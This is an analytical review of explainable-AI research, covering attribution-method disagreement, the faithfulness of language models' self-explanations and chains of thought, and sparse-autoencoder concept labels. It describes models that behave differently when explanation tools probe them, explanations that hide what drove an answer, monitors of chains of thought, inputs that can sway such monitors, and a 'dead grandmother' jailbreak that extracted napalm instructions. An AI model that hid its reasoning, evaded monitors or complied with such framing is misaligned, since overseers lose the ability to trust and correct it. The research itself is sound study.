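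The most ambitious reuse came from researchers at the company Arthur and the University of Maryland. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to be accurate and to produce matching explanations at the same time. During training, a network minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{disagreement},$$

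where the disagreement is between Vanilla Gradients and Integrated Gradients and falls as their scores and rankings become more correlated. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on agreement.

On California housing data that the network hadn't seen, training with $\lambda=0.5$ raised the two methods' pairwise rank agreement from 87 to 96 percent. It also raised agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which played no part in the training, from 56 to 79 percent. The cost in accuracy depended on the dataset:

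| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues call the drop in performance acceptable because the networks still beat a linear model, which needs no separate explanation. But on the housing data, the network lost about half of its lead over the linear model.

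A network could also make explanations agree by making them all equally useless. To check for this, the researchers added random features that couldn't help with prediction and counted how often one appeared among an explanation's top five. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8 to 9.1 percent. Most of their results support their conclusion that the training doesn't corrupt explanations. But for SHAP on the housing data, the rate rose from 8.7 to 20.4 percent, so the check is worth repeating on any new dataset. They also acknowledge that agreement alone doesn't make a model more interpretable, and that they didn't test whether people judge such models better.

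### Agreement in medical studies

In 2025 and 2026, several medical studies compared explanation methods with the same or similar measures. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* uses rank agreement to measure how explanations change as cancer cases become rarer in a model's training data. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that no two of its methods had a rank correlation above 0.11, and warns that a clinician who sees only one method's explanation may be misled. It also calls the belief that SHAP and LIME agree an "unchallenged assumption", although the group had challenged it in 2022, so medical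 researchers do not always learn of the problem from the group's papers.

Some researchers read too much into agreement between explanation methods. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found that SHAP and LIME picked the same top three features (the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age) and concluded that these are "indisputably the core predictors". That may well be true, since doctors already use pumping capacity to assess heart failure, but the agreement is weak evidence for it. Both methods work by feeding altered patient data to the same model, and the group's attack had fooled both. Even a faithful explanation would describe the model, not the disease. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most attribution methods measure associations, and that researchers rarely state the assumptions needed to read them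 as causes.

Agreement between methods is still useful as a sanity check, which is the only use Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend for it. If all the methods give the same answer, the analyst's choice of method can't have determined that answer.

### Has everyday practice changed?

There is little evidence that these findings changed how explanations are tested and used. Schwarzschild and colleagues reported that SHAP's software had more than 6 million downloads in one month around the start of 2023, almost three years after Lakkaraju's group showed how to fool it.

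The best recent evidence comes from *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Lakkaraju and Rudin co-wrote. The paper surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular and only 10 because it had rigorous research behind it. Fifteen didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight hadn't tested faithfulness at all or had assumed it. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Only three named compliance with regulations as a goal, so the survey provides very little information about the influence of regulators.

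The sample is small and there was no earlier round for comparison, so it can't measure change. But people in the group's 2022 study also relied on a method's reputation, and the practice has evidently continued.

Researchers' own testing looks healthier. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 56 percent, the authors claimed to have tested faithfulness, but only 11 percent included a study with users, and 77 percent proposed yet another method. (The language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88 percent of 25 spot checks.)

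In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls helping to organize a 2023 workshop on practical uses of explanations, which attracted surprisingly few papers on such uses. One exception was a paper that used explanations to improve solar cell manufacturing. Srinivas is unsure whether the field has made any measurable claim about models that has held up.

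### Should anyone explain black boxes?

Rudin has long held that people making high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models. In a well-known 2019 paper, she argued that post hoc explanations are too often unfaithful. She gave another reason in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Data about loans, crime and health are noisy, which makes it hard to tell a good complex model from a good simple one. Many different models then fit the data about equally well. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set, and some of the models in it are likely to be simple. She and her collaborators have proved, under general conditions, that simple models can match complex ones when the data are noisy.

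Rudin came to this view while working on New York's power grid, where a black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could read them and point out errors in the data, and accuracy rose well above the black box's.

This is a serious challenge to the group's work, because much of its evidence comes from loan and bail data, where Rudin thinks nobody needs a black box. If she is right, the bank could replace its model with a readable one and would need neither of the conflicting explanations. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their ordinary networks beat a linear model's accuracy by three to eight points. That does not show she is wrong, because a linear model is only one kind of readable model, and a short set of rules or a small decision tree might have done better.

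Her argument is weaker for images and text. The 2026 position paper she co-wrote accepts that nobody knows how to build readable versions of many modern models, and that post hoc methods are often the only tools available. Some researchers are trying to remove this limit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for building interpretability into language models during training, because explanations produced after ordinary training aren't guaranteed to match the model's predictions.

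In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with 49 authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose abandoning post hoc explanation as a way to earn users' trust. They argue that if a simple explanation matched a complex model completely, the model wouldn't be a black box and would need no explanation. Otherwise, they say, the explanation is unfaithful, or at least nobody knows how faithful it is. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even though it came with explanations. They want experts to verify a system's outputs instead, as medicine did with acetaminophen, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works.

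The dilemma proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can leave out most of a model and still get one important fact right, such as that the model uses race. Such a fact was enough to put off most of the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment. Checking outputs wouldn't replace explanations, because it could show that a bank's model predicts defaults well without telling a refused applicant whether her postcode counted against her. Afroogh and colleagues still see a role for studying models' internals, and they accept that explanation tools help developers find bugs.

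### Earlier critics

Others had found fault with explanation methods before the group did. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image models with random numbers and showed that some explanation methods still produced nearly the same pictures. In a paper published in 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues changed images so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the explanation changed completely even though the model's prediction stayed the same. Other researchers had manipulated explanations of neural networks by then, and Rudin had made her case against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

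"Fooling LIME and SHAP" made a more practical attack, on the two tools that analysts commonly use on tables of data about people. The attacker only had to build a model that behaved differently when the tools were probing it.

It is less clear that the group was the first to find that explanation methods disagree. In 2021, a year before the group's study, Michael Neely and colleagues compared LIME, attention weights and several other explanations of language-processing models, and found that in most cases none of them agreed. Krishna and colleagues added interviews with practitioners, a wider range of data and a set of measures based on what those practitioners said they looked at. Neely and colleagues had also warned that rank correlation between explanations doesn't measure their quality. Krishna and colleagues used it only to measure disagreement, so the warning applies less to them than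 to later authors who treat a high correlation as proof of quality.

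## Do the same problems affect explanations of language models?

Suppose the bank instead gives the applicant's details to a language model and asks for a decision with reasons. The model might reply, "Refuse. Her debts are too large for her income." Researchers call the model's stated reason for its answer a self-explanation. If the model writes out reasoning steps before it answers, those steps are a chain of thought. Both are easy to read, and neither needs a separate method like LIME. But a model can write a sentence about debt whether or not debt affected its decision.

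Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that language models' explanations of their own answers are plausible by default but not guaranteed to be faithful, because of how developers train the models. Developers first train a model on trillions of words of human writing, so it learns to produce what a person would be likely to say. They then train it on people's ratings of its answers, and raters prefer explanations that make sense to them. Neither stage compares the explanation with the computation behind the answer, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the second stage may even make explanations less faithful.

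Lakkaraju's group doesn't think every explanation has to be faithful. A student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, even if the model simply memorized 120. But if a model predicts epilepsy from the day of the week of the appointment and its explanation cites blood counts, a doctor may accept a prediction that should have been rejected.

The paper's evidence is a review of other researchers' tests and a few exchanges with GPT-3.5, with no new experiment. In the best-known test, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". This pushed models towards "(A)" on the next question, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In one of the exchanges, GPT-3.5 was asked whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in was plausible. It chose option B, "plausible", and its explanation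 was that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, now "implausible", and its explanation was that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins.

Another example is less convincing. GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to make napalm and named "napalm" as one of the important words in the request, then complied when the user put the same request in a story about a dead grandmother. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the word wasn't the real reason for the refusal. But the word may have caused the first refusal, and the story may have outweighed it the second time.

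Such examples show that unfaithful self-explanations occur, but not how often. The suggestion that more plausible explanations tend to be less faithful is a conjecture, and later evidence doesn't support it. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports that plausibility and faithfulness rose together, though on a small sample.

### Can a chain of thought be made more faithful?

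Agarwal and colleagues recommended trying fine-tuning, better examples in the prompt, and methods that look inside the model. A few months later the group tested a version of each in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024). They used early answering, a test from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researcher cuts the chain of thought short, asks the model for its answer, and repeats this with more and more of the chain. If the model gives its final answer before reading any of the steps, the steps probably didn't produce it.

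Let $p(t)$ be the probability that the model gives to its final answer after reading a fraction $t$ of the chain. The score is the area above that curve:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\int_0^1 \bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

If the probability starts at 0.9 and stays there, the score is 0.1. If it starts at 0.2 and climbs steadily to 1, the score is 0.4. These were the scores when the researchers simply asked each model to reason step by step:

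| Model | Algebra | Logic | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three models but had the lowest faithfulness scores. Lanham and colleagues had also found that larger models did worse on most of their tasks. The low scores are partly a result of how faithfulness is measured. GPT-4 got 90 percent of the misconception questions right and did just as well without a chain of thought, so its answers barely depended on the chain. Even a chain that correctly explained why an answer is true would score close to zero on those questions.

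In the first approach, the researchers put sample questions with chains of thought into the prompt, in some versions choosing the chains with the highest scores. The largest gains were modest. GPT-4's score on the misconception questions rose from 0.04 to 0.11 while its accuracy fell from 90 to 82 percent, and GPT-3.5's score on logic rose from 0.40 to 0.47. Ley and colleagues say that examples improved faithfulness on nearly all datasets and models but lowered accuracy somewhat. In their significance tests, however, only 12 of 72 comparisons with plain step-by-step prompting reached the 5 percent threshold. Only one of those 12 was for Llama, and it used randomly chosen examples.

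The second approach was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected chains. It raised GPT-3.5's logic score to 0.51, the clearest success in the study. On Llama, however, the best chains raised the same score only from 0.41 to 0.44, while training on questions and answers with no reasoning raised it to 0.65. It is therefore hard to attribute much of the improvement from fine-tuning to the faithful examples.

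For the third approach, the researchers edited Llama's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on each of the model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) to predict whether a chain would score above or below the median. They then shifted the activity of the two, four or eight most predictive heads in the "faithful" direction while the model answered. No setting improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both main datasets, and the heads that worked best differed between datasets.

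The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), one of the best-known safety documents of that year, cites both of the group's papers. OpenAI published it with its reasoning model o1, which the company hoped to monitor by reading its chains of thought, if these "accurately reflect the model's thinking, an open research question". The report cites the two papers, alongside those of Lanham and Turpin, as evidence that the question is open, but doesn't use the group's methods or discuss their results. OpenAI tried monitoring despite this doubt, and the same section describes a monitor that flagged 0.17 percent of more than 100,000 of the model's responses as deceptive.

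### Do self-explanations help predict what a model will do?

More recent work gives self-explanations a better report. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They showed a second model, the predictor, how a first model had answered a question about, say, a patient with chest pain. The predictor then had to guess the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, once with the first model's explanation and once without. If $A$ is the share of correct guesses, the normalized gain is

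$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If explanations raise the share of correct predictions from 70 to 79 percent, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

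About 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

This result is compatible with what Agarwal and colleagues wrote, because self-explanations can be informative on average and still mislead in a particular case. The average is therefore of little help to a doctor treating one patient. The findings on social bias are harder to reconcile. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found cases where explanations hid the influence of social bias. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations on their income questions were not misleading more often when race, sex or age changed, though the gain was smallest, at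 6 percent, on moral dilemmas like the one with the car.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations helped the predictor more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the unrelated models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the gain. The predictor therefore benefited mostly from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer, which is close to what Lakkaraju's group means by plausibility.

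Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, deny that language models have access to the processes that produce their answers. This conflicts with Mayne and colleagues' reading of their result. The data don't quite settle the disagreement, since the same network produces both the decision and the explanation. Tendencies common to both could make a model a slightly better guide to its own behaviour without it inspecting its own workings.

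### Do the tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues mainly criticize how explanations are tested. Many tests, including the group's own PGI measure, alter the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. This assumes that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning, yet a language model's answer can change when a comma is missing or when the same prompt is run twice. It also assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. A model may even answer from what it learned in training instead of from the input. Some models still output a sentiment after the researcher has deleted every word that expressed one.

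Simple randomness doesn't explain most of the failures that Mayne and colleagues measured. They estimated that a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, one of the models they tested, despite the model's inconsistency, but the actual gain was 35 percent. Part of the complaint doesn't apply to early answering, because it shortens the chain of thought without changing the question.

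The general worry about explanations of language models is still justified, though. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested feature attributions for seven language models by keeping only the highest-ranked fifth of the words and comparing the effect with that of keeping random words. On one reasoning task, the words ranked highest by Llama 3.2's attention weights beat random words 86 percent of the time when the researchers deleted all the other words. When they instead replaced the other words with words from other examples, the figure dropped to 43 percent, worse than chance. Han and colleagues had found the same problem with life expectancy predictions, where the choice of disturbance determined which explanation method did best. Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable relation between these scores and agreement with the words that people had marked as important.

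*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes training models with a test that alters their input. For example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" to the question may change the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". A faithful explanation should mention the word if it changed the answer and leave it out otherwise. The researchers rewarded two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, for explanations that did this.

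Before training, mention and influence were almost uncorrelated. After training, their correlation for inserted words was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. Cheah and colleagues report still higher scores with hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". But the text gives identical hint scores for two different kinds of training, so the inserted-word results are safer to rely on. The gains carried over to question sets the models hadn't trained on, but much less from one kind of alteration to the other. Llama reached only 0.18 on hints after training on inserted words, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

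Cheah and colleagues also note that they used the untrained model's answers to decide which words were influential and didn't update these labels as the model changed. A model could therefore raise its score partly by changing its decisions to fit the old labels.

If Herrewijnen and colleagues are right about altered inputs, this training rewards the wrong thing, so those two papers disagree. But Cheah's success is compatible with Ley's failure. Ley and colleagues measured whether the answer depended on the written reasoning. Cheah's models wrote their explanations after answering, so their answers could not depend on the explanations, and even a perfectly accurate explanation would fail the early answering test.

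### Naming what is inside

Agarwal and colleagues' third suggestion was to explain a model from its internal activity, without relying on what it writes. Usha Bhalla and Suraj Srinivas have done much of the group's work on this. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) starts with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. A person can't tell what a list means by reading the numbers.

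SpLiCE rewrites a picture's list as a sum of a few named concepts. Its vocabulary consists of the 10,000 commonest single words and 5,000 commonest two-word phrases in a huge collection of captions, after the researchers removed near-duplicates. CLIP turns each of these into a list of numbers as well. Pictures and text occupy different regions of CLIP's number space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average of each. If $z$ is the picture and the columns of $C$ are the concepts, it then looks for weights $w$ that make

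$$\lVert z-Cw\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

small, with no weight below zero. This is essentially the form in which *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) presents the method. The second term charges for every bit of weight, so most concepts end up with none. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter description. The result might be 0.4 × "birthday party" + 0.2 × "coffee" + 0.1 × "silver", though Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 concepts. They rule out negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. Nobody knows what minus "tiger" looks like.

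The method works only if CLIP combines concepts roughly by adding them. To check this, the researchers pasted two pictures into one and found that the list for the combined picture was close to the average of the two separate lists. They also used SpLiCE to find that "woman" and "swimwear" tend to occur together in CIFAR100, a standard image collection, because many of its photographs of women show them in swimwear.

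SpLiCE's sums sort pictures into categories almost as well as CLIP's original lists, but they don't reproduce those lists closely. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part covers things like lighting rather than meaning. Leaving it out is reasonable when describing a picture, but may make the sums inadequate for explaining another model built on CLIP, since that model could be using the missing part.

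A sparse autoencoder does a similar job without a fixed vocabulary. One half of the network turns a model's internal activity into thousands of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and the other half rebuilds the activity from those values. The network is trained to rebuild the activity accurately while using few active features. The features have no names, so people or another language model must label each one, for example "references to Paris", based on what activates it.

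### Changing the explanation to see if the output changes

If a feature stands for Paris, turning it up should make the model write more about Paris. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) based a test on this idea in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They translated a model's activity into labelled features, raised one feature above all the others, translated the result back and let the model continue writing. They counted how often the intended topic appeared and checked whether the text still made sense.

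The test covered four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, and used 210 open-ended prompts and ten concrete topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco. Besides sparse autoencoders, the researchers tried probes (classifiers trained to detect a single concept) and two "lens" methods, which translate internal activity directly into the model's vocabulary.

All the methods could sometimes steer the output, but their success varied with the topic and the model. The lens methods did best. Bhalla and colleagues attributed the autoencoders' weaker results largely to wrong labels, and those of the probes largely to accidental patterns in their training data. Strong interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

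The comparison somewhat favoured the lens methods, because each of their features is a word or part of a word and the test checked for words. A successful intervention also shows only that a feature can cause a certain kind of text. If strengthening a "coffee" feature makes the model write about coffee, the model may still have mentioned coffee for another reason in the case someone wants explained. Even so, the test can identify a label that has no effect at all, which a person can't do just by reading the explanation.

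### Labels that move and concepts that bend

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, which first appeared in May 2025, applies the group's old question about stability to these labels. Its premise is that a small change to a text should only slightly change the concepts detected in it. The researchers searched for small changes that violate this premise. In most settings, they could alter the concepts an autoencoder detected while the language model's own activity stayed much the same. This is a problem for using the labels to monitor a model, since whoever writes the input could also influence the monitor's results. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues had shown the same weakness years earlier in explanations of image models.

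Other concepts cause problems even without an attacker. An autoencoder's feature is a single direction in the model's activity, and its value measures how far the activity goes in that direction. This suits a concept like "references to Paris", which is absent or present to some degree. Temperature is harder to represent because the model's activity may follow a curve as temperature rises, and a single direction can't capture a curve. Researchers call such a shape a manifold.

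An autoencoder can still cover the curve with many features, each active over a short stretch, and this is roughly what Bhalla and colleagues found in their April 2026 paper on concept manifolds. Each feature may be accurate for its stretch, but someone who reads the labels one at a time could find "freezing", "mild" and "around 30 degrees" and never learn that the model represents them as points on one scale. Turning up a true temperature feature should make the weather in the model's text steadily warmer, but turning up "mild" would not.
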